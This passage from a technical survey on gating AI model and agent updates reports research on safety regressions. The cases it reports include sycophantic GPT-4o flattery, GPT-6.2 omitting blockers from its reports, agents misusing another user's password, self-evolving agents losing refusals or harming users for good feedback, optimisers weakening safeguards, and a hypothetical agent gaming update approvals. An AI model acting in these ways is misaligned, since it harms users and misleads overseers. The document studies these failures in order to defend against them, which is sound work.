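A method that reduces one kind of regression can increase another. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause an error. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of test images were safe from attack with the old model but not with the new one.

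The researchers then fine-tuned the new model with focal distillation in ten such updates. Compared with installing the new model as it was, this lowered the negative flip rate on ordinary images by an average of 1.58 points but raised the rate of newly vulnerable images by 11.05 points. In the worst case, errors on ordinary images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while the share of images on which an attack succeeded rose from 41% to 84%. A gate that tested only ordinary images would have accepted that update. The fine-tuning used only ordinary images, which probably explains much of the increase in vulnerability.

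Robustness-congruent training applies the same idea to attacked images. For each training image, the program searches for a small change that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the model on the changed image with this loss:

loss = γ × ordinary loss + α × distance from the new robust model + β × R × distance from the old model

R is 1 if the old model still classifies the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the old model guides training only on images where it resisted the attack. The three weights add up to 1. The new robust model is the one the operator was about to install, and training starts from it.

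On average, this reduced ordinary negative flips by 1.00 point and newly vulnerable images by 0.18 points, but the overall share of images on which attacks succeeded rose by 0.29 points. Compared with installing the new model unchanged, the method mainly improved ordinary accuracy without sacrificing much robustness, and it did little to prevent robustness regressions.

Angioni and colleagues also prove that limiting regressions doesn't slow the usual rate of learning. With n training examples, the model's error relative to the best model that satisfies the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The best model that satisfies the limit may still be less accurate than the best one without it, and more data doesn't close that gap.

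### When stored data depends on the old model

Some updated models have to work with data that the old model produced. An image search system, for example, finds matches by comparing embeddings, the numerical codes that a model produces for images. Unless the new model's embeddings are compatible with the stored ones, the operator has to reprocess the whole collection before switching models, which can take weeks or months for billions of images.

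Even with compatible embeddings, search can get worse partway through an upgrade. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) studies upgrades in which an operator installs a compatible model immediately and reprocesses the collection gradually. Search may be less accurate with 20% of the images reprocessed than with none. A query from the new model can match a wrong image that has a new embedding more closely than the right image, if the right one still has its old embedding.

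Their training loss includes this comparison:

loss = −log [A / (A + B + C)]

A measures the similarity between an image's new embedding and its old one. B adds up the similarities between the image's new embedding and the old embeddings of different objects, and C does the same for the new embeddings of those objects. Earlier methods used only A and B. Adding C also trains the image's new embedding to be more similar to its old one than to the new embeddings of different objects. Zhang and colleagues reprocess the least distinctive images first, because these can improve the most.

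An agent that searches its memory by embedding could have the same problem when its embedding model changes. A gate that tests only the start and end of the changeover would miss the dip, so it should also test the mixed index, for instance when 20% and 50% of the memories have new embeddings.

### Agents with fixed weights

When only the harness changes, the proposer can limit regressions by making smaller edits, which broke fewer queries in Irankhah and Arif's retrieval tests. A small edit is also easier to diagnose and undo. If a proposal combines a useful instruction with a harmful one, the gate has to accept or reject both.

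But splitting a good edit into parts means testing it on more pairs. Suppose an edit gains 2 points with 10% of cases discordant, and each half gains 1 point with 5% discordant. The whole edit needs about 1,540 pairs, while each half needs about 3,090, so testing both halves takes four times as many pairs as testing the whole. It would usually take fewer pairs to test related changes together and separate them only if the gate rejects the combination.

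Limiting where an edit applies also helps, as separate memory did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The limit is most reliable when code outside the agent decides which skill to load. The gate can then run most of its tests on tasks that load the skill, plus a few to check that the loading works. A prompt instruction such as "use this only for refunds" protects much less, because the model may misread it.

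Repairing a rejected candidate can save some of its gain, as with the calendar lesson that passed after the system narrowed it. A safe procedure would be:

1. Tell the proposer what kind of case broke, without showing it the protected cases themselves.
2. Ask for a narrower condition or a smaller change, not another general improvement.
3. Run all the checks again, using fresh cases where possible, and count the repair as another candidate when controlling for chance.

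### A direct comparison from 2026

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* capped lost answers in a November 2026 experiment that directly compared a narrow rule outside the model with fine-tuning. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers multiple-choice questions about images. Some questions have no correct option, and the update should make the model choose "none of the above" for those.

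The narrow rule leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier uses the scores the model gives every possible first token of its answer to estimate whether the question is answerable. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program replaces the answer with "none of the above". The threshold is the highest that stays within the cap. The rule can never replace a correct answer with a different ordinary option, but it can't fix a wrong answer to an answerable question.

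The table counts lost and fixed answers among 5,626 answerable questions.

| Update | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.63% | – | – |
| Narrow rule, cap of 0% | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow rule, cap of 0.5% | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| Narrow rule, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with an image-text matching signal | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
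| Plain fine-tuning | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |

The better choice depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They made up 47% of this test, far more than most users would ask. If a break and a fix count equally, plain fine-tuning beats the rule with a 0.5% cap only when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. If a break counts as much as two fixes, the threshold rises to about 23%.

Fine-tuning did less damage on a second set of images. It lost 4 of the 912 answerable questions, fixed 5, and handled 71% of the unanswerable ones correctly. The rule with the 0.5% cap lost none and handled 66% of the unanswerable ones correctly. So the number of regressions from fine-tuning can vary greatly between test sets. The study also used only one training run for each method. The cap doesn't guarantee a limit on losses, since the rule with a 1% cap lost 1.24% of answers on the main test.

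This test used a small model on multiple-choice questions, not an agent. Research on compatible training continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). But the experiments on distillation, adapters and interpolation described above used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and none used tools. A more useful test would put ordinary and compatibility-trained candidate updates to a current agent through the same gate, repeat the incumbent's runs to measure noise, and compare the final gains after many updates.

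## Safety behaviour that task scores do not protect

An update can make an agent both more useful and less safe. Suppose a candidate refuses fewer requests than the incumbent. In 1,000 test cases, it completes 20 legitimate requests that the incumbent refused, but it also carries out 3 harmful ones. With 20 fixes and 3 breaks, the candidate passes McNemar's test (p is about 0.0002), and it would still show a net gain even if each break counted as much as six fixes.

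Losses of safety behaviour are hard to catch because harm is rare, so few test cases reveal it. Safeguards such as asking for confirmation also take time and steps, so an update that removes one can raise the task score. Where several safeguards protect against the same harm, removing one may change nothing the gate measures.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents' safety before and after they learned from their own work. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and wrote strategies for itself based on its attempts, with no change to its weights. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fixing bugs rarely calls for a refusal, so a gate that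 scored only those tasks would probably have missed the loss. Refusals fell by more than twice as much as successful attacks rose, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

Weight updates had a similar effect. Every model trained on data it had generated scored lower on safety tests afterwards. A computer-use agent trained on its recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.

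Agents can also learn to earn good feedback at the user's expense. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory held past actions and the feedback they had received. In one, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the business. The cases were designed to tempt the agent, so that rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

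### Updates to released models

Developers' release checks can miss safety regressions too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results.

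The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A gate that tests each change separately therefore also needs to test the combination.

OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began a full rollback the next day. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests of hallucination and deception had mainly tracked progress. OpenAI said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the live comparison looked good. It also began adding sycophancy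 tests to its release process. The new criteria will probably block some good updates, because testers' impressions can be wrong.

Running the same prompts on successive releases of a model can show whether its safety changes. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their four successors. Human raters scored how harmful the answers were. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 4–7% of the prompts, and GPT-5 to 26–27%. The rate for Claude Sonnet rose from under 3% in version 3.5 to 19–20% in version 4.5. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. Harmful answers became slightly less common in the Pixtral and Qwen successors.

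The directions of these changes are more reliable than their sizes. The paper reports an overall increase of 8% for GPT, but its rates for the two models imply about 21 percentage points. All the prompts were adversarial, so the study can't show whether the newer GPT and Claude models refused fewer harmless requests, which would have been an improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, improved on one kind of safety behaviour and got worse on another. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, so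 users may unknowingly rely on incomplete work.

A gate that counted only improper actions would have recorded an improvement. OpenAI found the change in omissions because it tests for them separately, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers them in a section called "Blocker Deception". The company released the model and added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. Operators who use the model in their own harness would need similar instructions, and a later harness update could remove them.

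### How many tests a rare harm needs

If an update causes a new harm in 0.8% of the relevant cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 independent cases is 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. Liu and Long (2026) therefore calculate in *Masked Erosion* that a gate that rejects any update that causes new harm needs about 200 paired cases, or 400 runs, to have that chance of catching this one.

Each test case for a safety behaviour must give the agent an opportunity to do the harm, for example by putting another user's password in its notes. If one ordinary request in ten contains such an opportunity, the gate needs 2,000 sampled requests to include 200 that test the behaviour. Writing the test cases deliberately requires only 200.

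An 80% chance of detecting a harm is a weaker standard than the 95% confidence used in the 59-case calculation. At 95% confidence, ruling out a 0.8% harm takes 373 clean cases, and ruling out a harm to one user in 10,000 takes about 30,000. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a harm that rare could still affect 50,000 people.

Noise can also make a veto reject harmless updates. If rerunning an unchanged agent produces a new harm in 0.8% of cases, a veto on 200 cases will reject 80% of harmless updates. The gate can compare the two versions' harm rates instead, but distinguishing 0.8% from 2.5% takes about 700 runs of each version.

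### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

So and colleagues studied how a gate can gradually remove safeguards that cover the same harm. In one of their two environments, an agent works in simulated apps (AppWorld) and has notes containing login details. In the harm tests, the note for the app it needs holds another user's working password. The harness has four written safeguards:

- **Owner label:** each note names the user it belongs to.
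- **Matching rule:** the agent may use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule:** the agent may use only the requester's credentials.

The researchers measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, using a program that detects any use of the other person's account. The table shows some of the results for their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

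| Safeguards present | Share of harm tests with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule only | 16.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

A harness counts as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. Its margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push the rate above that limit. The full harness has a margin of 2, because removing both the owner label and the matching rule raises the rate to 5.8%. A harness with only the owner label has the same 0% harm rate in ordinary tests, but its margin is 1 because it has no backup safeguard.

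A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. Deletions that left the harness protected caused new harm in 1.6% of harm tests, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. A gate that runs four harm tests would detect the first kind only about 6% of the time.

The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service where the agent deletes old entries. In its harm tests, the notes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. The safeguards are instructions to stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid unnecessary admin rights and do a trial run before any broad deletion.

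The study ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, the researchers proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each round, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops had eight rounds of 40 tasks each, and about four of the 40 were harm tests. The table compares five of the rules in AppWorld, with six loops per rule.

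| Gate | Harm evidence it used | Loops left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with a weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm | About 4 tests per round | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with a large harm audit | 120 runs per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with removal tests | 30 runs per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
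| McNemar's test | None | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The greedy gate removed most of the safeguards without improving on the starting harness, which solved 40% of ordinary tasks. The large audit kept every harness protected, but five of its six final versions had a margin of only 1. McNemar's test kept the most margin without using separate evidence of harm, but only because deleting these safeguards hardly changed task success.

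### Why a significance test deletes costly safeguards

Whether a gate accepts a deletion depends on how large its effect on task success is compared with the noise:

z = average gain × √n / standard deviation of the change per task

Here n is the number of tasks. A greedy gate accepts a deletion with a probability of about Φ(z), and a gate that uses McNemar's test at the 5% level accepts it with a probability of about Φ(z − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the deletion has no effect, z is 0, so the greedy gate accepts it up to half the time and the McNemar gate about 5% of the time. If z is 3, the probabilities are nearly 100% for the greedy gate and 91% for the McNemar gate.

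In AppWorld, the deletions had little effect on task success, so the greedy gate accepted or rejected them largely by chance. It accepted 48% of them, while McNemar's test accepted 4%. However, McNemar's test would accept a real 7.5-point improvement only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Its protection can also fail over many rounds, and in a 64-round simulation it left the harness unprotected 19% of the time.

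The safeguards lowered task success in OpsSim much more when the agent had only three steps per task. DeepSeek then solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard could therefore produce a real gain in task success, which a significance test is designed to accept. McNemar's test left 7 of 12 loops unprotected, and the greedy gate left 11 of 12. With a fourth step, the safeguards no longer lowered the score, and McNemar's test left only 2 of 12 unprotected.

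So and colleagues then had the owner fail to reply on some tasks, to vary how much one safeguard hindered the agent. The table shows how many of six loops McNemar's test left unprotected. A dash marks a combination they didn't run.

| Task success lost by asking the owner | 20 tasks per round | 40 tasks per round | 120 tasks per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | 0 | – |
| 3 points | – | 0 | 5 |
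| 8 points | – | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | – |
| 32 points | – | 4 | – |

Larger batches made the gate more likely to accept updates that removed safeguards that only slightly lowered task scores, because it could detect smaller gains. McNemar's test requires at least five fixes, which is 25% of a 20-task batch, 12.5% of a 40-task batch and about 4% of a 120-task batch.

The 120-task results overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers drew those batches from only 60 tasks in each pool and counted repeats separately. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. The comparison between 20-task and 40-task batches doesn't have this problem.

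Adding ordinary test cases, which usually improves a gate, can therefore make it worse at preserving safeguards. Adding harm tests helps if they can detect the loss of a safeguard. In a version of OpsSim where each danger had only one safeguard, the gate with a veto left 5 of 6 loops unprotected when 10% of tasks were harm tests, but only 1 of 6 when half were. With a 120-run audit, all six loops kept every safeguard. But when safeguards overlapped, the gate with a veto accepted all 17 deletions that were masked by another safeguard, even when half of each batch was harm tests.

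### What a lost backup costs later

A smaller margin does no immediate harm, but it can matter when the operator changes the model. On AppWorld, So and colleagues took the final harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek and ran them with the weaker Qwen3-30B. The harnesses gated by McNemar's test led to misuse in 0.4% of harm tests, compared with 30% for those from the other gates.

With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the matching rule worked on its own. Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, relied mainly on the owner label. It misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs without the label, 9 of 40 with only the label, and 2 of 200 with the label and at least one other safeguard. An operator who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose protection without changing the harness.

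Switching to a stronger model was much less risky. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two groups of harnesses differed by only 2.5 points. Qwen3-30B solved about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work, but some might use a weak model as an emergency backup or for requests that look easy.

When a language model was free to rewrite the harness, it tended to weaken the wording of safeguards and rarely deleted a whole one. For example, it required the account check only if the agent was already uncertain about the owner. Of ten accepted edits to safety text, seven relaxed a check. The ten edits together raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the gate accepted them for a real gain.

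Safeguards can also fail when their text stays the same. The researchers ran GEPA, a standard prompt optimiser, three times with only task success as the score. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had changed the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored password. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting harness. A model that checked the safety text for weakened rules missed this change.

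### Freezing safety text and testing removals

The simplest remedy is to stop the proposer from editing safeguards. In four of the free-rewriting loops, So and colleagues restored the original safety text in every candidate before testing it. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than with any other gate in these loops, and had a 1.9% misuse rate with Qwen3-30B.

The operator has to know which text to freeze. One final harness had a new tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. GEPA's change to the notes would also have passed if the operator had frozen only the credential rules. But freezing everything also keeps burdensome safeguards that add little.

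The other remedy is to test what would happen if a safeguard failed. For each candidate that passes the greedy rule, the gate:

1. removes one safeguard temporarily;
2. runs 30 harm tests and checks that the harm rate is at most 5%;
3. puts the safeguard back and repeats the test for each of the others;
4. accepts the candidate only if every version passes.

A candidate that passes the gate should still be safe if any one safeguard fails. The table compares both remedies with three other gates in three-step OpsSim, where safeguards are costly. The starting harness solved 27% of ordinary tasks.

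| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Ordinary tasks solved | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 100% | 28.8% |
| McNemar's test | 4 of 6 | 100% | 13.3% |
| McNemar's test, with a limit on extra harm | 2 of 6 | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| Greedy, with the ask-the-owner rule frozen | 0 of 6 | 94.6% | 0% |
| Greedy, with removal tests | 0 of 6 | 64.6% | 0% |

Freezing the ask-the-owner rule lowered task success by about 5 points, while removal tests lowered it by 35. Freezing the rule was a good choice because the researchers had already found that the rule was enough by itself for this model. The removal tests kept three safeguards, which lowered task success more but preserved a backup.

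The limit on extra harm failed because it applied to the average over all 40 tasks. It allowed harm to rise by up to 10 points, but only about four of the tasks could show any harm, so almost any rise on those four fit within the limit. A gate should calculate harm rates over the harm tests alone.

Removal tests have weaknesses. A safeguard combination with a true harm rate of 10% passes 30 tests about 18% of the time, and the gate accepted wrongly in 4 of its 22 decisions. The gate also checks whether safeguards exist more than how well they work, and all three free-rewriting loops that used it let the proposer weaken the matching rule. Running the tests with the weaker model prevented all deletions in six AppWorld loops, so that version protected the agent about as well as freezing the safeguards but needed many more runs.

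The study shows how these gates can fail, but not how often they do in practice. It covers two environments with one harm and four safeguards each, and most loops used planted deletions. In three other tests, strong models mostly avoided the harm without written safeguards. On customer-service tasks, for example, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes even after the researchers removed the instruction to do so. The researchers also wrote down their predictions in advance. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, 7 met the criteria exactly, and none of the misses reversed a claim.

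### A gate with two safety limits

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a small loop for improving safety. Its harness uses keyword rules to detect risky requests, adds safety instructions, marks untrusted text as data and can block dangerous replies. In each round, a second model reads recent failures and proposes one change. The gate accepts the change if the rate of unsafe answers doesn't rise, the rate of refusing harmless requests rises by no more than 2 points, and at least one of the two rates falls.

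The first run had seven rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 and produced eight candidates. The gate accepted two and rejected five, and the researchers interrupted the test of the eighth. Simple checks had already blocked five more proposals, four of them for wording that weakened safety.

The gate rejected one candidate because of a missing result. The candidate and the current version had each given one unsafe answer, but a platform error had removed one of the candidate's 90 cases. The gate therefore compared 1/90 (1.11%) with 1/89 (1.12%) and counted the difference as an increase in harm. The researchers changed the gate to compare only cases with results for both versions, and it then accepted the candidate.

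The two acceptances also depended on very few cases. The first update cut refusals from 10 to 8 of 30 harmless requests, and the second cut unsafe answers from 1 to 0 of 90. One extra refusal among the 30 harmless requests would raise the refusal rate by 3.3 points, so the 2-point tolerance allowed none.

Both updates were instructions meant to reduce needless refusals, and they did more harm with a different model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which had no needless refusals to begin with. With the evolved harness, its success rate for harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. Overall, 10 cases broke and 4 were fixed, which could be chance (p = 0.18), but Khan and colleagues changed the gate to test both models and reject an update if harm rose on either.

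The stricter gate may have rejected a good candidate. It rejected one redesign because it gave three unsafe answers with Haiku instead of two. On 215 new attacks, the redesign gave no unsafe answers with GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with four for the harness in use. With Haiku, the redesign and the harness in use did equally well. A single run per model is too little evidence to reverse the decision.

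### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

A gate has to check for both unsafe answers and needless refusals, because checking only for the first would let through an agent that refuses everything, and checking only for the second would let through one that carries out every harmful request. An agent's rate of one doesn't reliably predict its rate of the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates for 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.03). The table shows four of these models on one benchmark.

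| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An update that improves this ability can reduce both kinds of error, but one that only changes how cautious the agent is will usually reduce one and increase the other.

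Khan and colleagues found such a trade-off in a later version of their harness. When the keyword rules detected no danger, the harness told the model so and asked it to complete the task. Attackers could evade the rules by replacing letters with numbers. On attacks disguised this way, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool tasks, compared with none without the harness. Rewording the instruction brought the rate back to 0%. But removing or rewording the instruction also increased refusals of harmless tool tasks on all four models tested, by 4 to 28 points.

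The gate therefore needs a separate limit for each rate, and enough cases of both kinds to measure them. The operator also has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one unsafe answer. That number depends on how much harm each error does. Wrongly refusing to delete a file is a minor inconvenience, while deleting the wrong one may be irreversible.

The grader also needs a separate check for each kind of error. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two language-model judges agreed closely about needless refusals but differed substantially about harmful answers. The Enmo judge at first counted a summary as obeying a malicious instruction when the summary only mentioned it. After Khan and colleagues corrected this, GPT-5.3-Codex followed none of the malicious instructions in the next set of tests, with or without the harness. A gate that relied on the original judge could have rejected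 an update for producing accurate summaries.

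## Controlling regressions over a long series of updates

A gate that works well for one update can still let an agent get worse over fifty. If it accepts 5% of useless candidates, then out of 50 it will accept 2.5 on average, and the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If some of the accepted candidates are slightly harmful, each of those lowers the standard that the next candidate has to meet.

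Small losses can add up over many updates. Many gates allow a small measured loss because noise would otherwise make them reject harmless updates. If a gate allows a loss of 1 point against the previous version, the agent can lose 20 points over 20 updates. If the gate instead compares every candidate with one fixed version, no accepted update can measure more than 1 point below that version.

Updates can keep breaking individual cases while the average score rises. Suppose each of ten accepted updates breaks 5% of the original cases that still work, and no later update repairs them. By the end, about 40% of the original cases have stopped working (1 − 0.95¹⁰), yet a cap of 5% per update would have allowed all ten updates. Updates can also conflict, which may be why performance declined in one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs as accepted rules accumulated.

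### Fixed and moving references in medical software

Drug regulators faced this problem first. They can approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than the current one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, treatment can get worse over a series of successful trials, an effect statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval.

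Each version was scored on sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

| Policy | Version the candidate must be acceptable against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Approves everything |
| Reset | The last approved version | Small losses add up |
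| Baseline | The first version | Later gains have no protection |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | Stricter tests, so it approves less |
| BABR | Every version approved so far, with a larger error budget after proven improvements | Tolerates occasional drops |
| Fixed | No update can pass | Never improves |

In one simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between them. Every candidate was acceptable compared with the one before it, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 approvals would lower both by 12.5. Under Reset, performance consistently ended well below that of the first version, while BAC and BABR prevented the decline.

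In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten rounds. Baseline did worst because, after the initial gains, almost any candidate could beat the first version. If an agent has improved from 80% to 90%, a gate that allows a 1-point loss against the original will accept a candidate that scores 79%. Reset had the best average performance because its tests were more lenient than those of BAC and BABR. A moving reference therefore protects recent gains that a fixed one can lose, but it can allow more drift.

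BAC avoids both problems by comparing the candidate with the oldest approved version first, then with each later one, and stopping at the first failure. The candidate has to pass every comparison, so the gate doesn't need to divide its error level among them. Running every old version of an agent would take a lot of compute. A compromise that takes less compute is to require acceptable results against only two versions, the first and the best one the gate has confirmed so far.

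BABR compares the number of bad approvals with the number of proven improvements. Feng and colleagues used proven improvements rather than total approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equivalent models. An agent rewarded for getting updates accepted might learn to do the same.

These two simulations assumed that patients and data sources stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error limits hold only under that assumption and studies approval policies for data that changes over time. Agents face the same difficulty whenever their users or tools change.

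US regulators once approved medical AI only in a "locked" form, so each later change needed a separate review. The current approach is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 version of guidance that the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, announced in December 2024. It recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
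- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. An agent's operator could write a similar plan, listing the types of update the gate may accept automatically and sending everything else to a person.

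### Spending an error budget

The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests. An operator who wants to keep it below 5% for a whole series can therefore divide the 5% among the tests. For a planned series of 50, each test could have a level of 0.1%. If the length of the series is unknown, test number k can have:

level = 5% / [k × (k + 1)]

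These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the series runs. The table shows what a candidate needs to pass McNemar's test at these levels. The last column is calculated for a true gain of 2 points, 10% discordant cases and an 80% chance of acceptance.

| Test | Error level | Fixes needed if there are no breaks | Paired cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with no shared budget | 5% | 5 | 1,540 |
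| Any of 50 tests with equal shares | 0.1% | 10 | 3,860 |
| 1st test with shrinking shares | 2.5% | 6 | 1,960 |
| 10th test with shrinking shares | 0.045% | 12 | 4,320 |
| 50th test with shrinking shares | 0.002% | 16 | 6,130 |

PACE would need to reach a wealth of 2,200 instead of 20 on the tenth test, which takes 19 fixes in a row instead of eight. If the number of cases stays the same, the gate becomes harder to pass with each test and may eventually accept almost nothing, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

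Feng and colleagues limit errors within a moving window, such as the last 15 rounds. Once a test leaves the window, its share of the error budget becomes available again. But the limit applies only within each window, so errors can still accumulate over a long series.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use an error budget to replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine requires. Their method, SGM, works as follows:

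1. The proposer suggests changes and may screen them on development cases.
2. The gate freezes the incumbent, one candidate, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It records a share of the error budget as spent before it sees any results.
4. It runs both versions on newly drawn cases and accepts the candidate only if the evidence passes at that error level.
5. It logs the result. Failed and interrupted tests still use up their share, and restarting the program doesn't refill the budget.

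There is at least a 95% chance that every accepted update raises the true average score, provided that the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same and the agent cannot change the evaluator, the cases or the budget log. Each test must also keep its stated error rate, even though earlier results influenced the candidate. This guarantee covers only the average, so an update that fixes 80 cases and breaks 50 can still pass.

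Wu and colleagues tested SGM on a small program that estimates integrals and can change its own precision setting, using 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that used only eight paired cases accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while SGM accepted none. The final success rate was 77.7% with SGM and 75.8% with the eight-case gate, but SGM used 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. In this experiment, the benefit came from testing on more cases, and the shared budget added nothing.

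A second simulation shows that the budget can make SGM miss improvements. Proposals could help, do nothing or do harm, and each case came out as either a fix or a break, which made the paired results as noisy as possible. When the best proposals gained 25 points, SGM accepted 5.03 improvements per run and the ordinary test accepted 5.36. When the best gained only 10 points, SGM accepted 0.32 and the ordinary test 1.30. SGM reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from about 4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of updates with no effect.

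Small improvements were rarely accepted late in a run. A 10-point gain passed the ordinary test 29% of the time, but only 5% of the time on SGM's tenth test. No test using the same 512 cases could have accepted it more than 15% of the time at that level. Wu and colleagues also prove that a gate of this type will eventually stop accepting updates if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, though their proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when.

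The method has worked on a real model, though only for two updates. An image classifier was trained further at several learning rates, and the gate compared the best resulting model with the current one on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. The gate accepted the first candidate, which fixed 3,941 cases and broke 954, and rejected the second, which fixed 401 and broke 405. On separate images, the first update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added only 0.04 percentage points.

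### A certificate for every edit

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* applies the same idea to a coding agent. The agent's base model stays fixed. It can propose changes to its step limit, its strategy instructions and how long it may explore before it has to edit a file. For each proposal, the gate:

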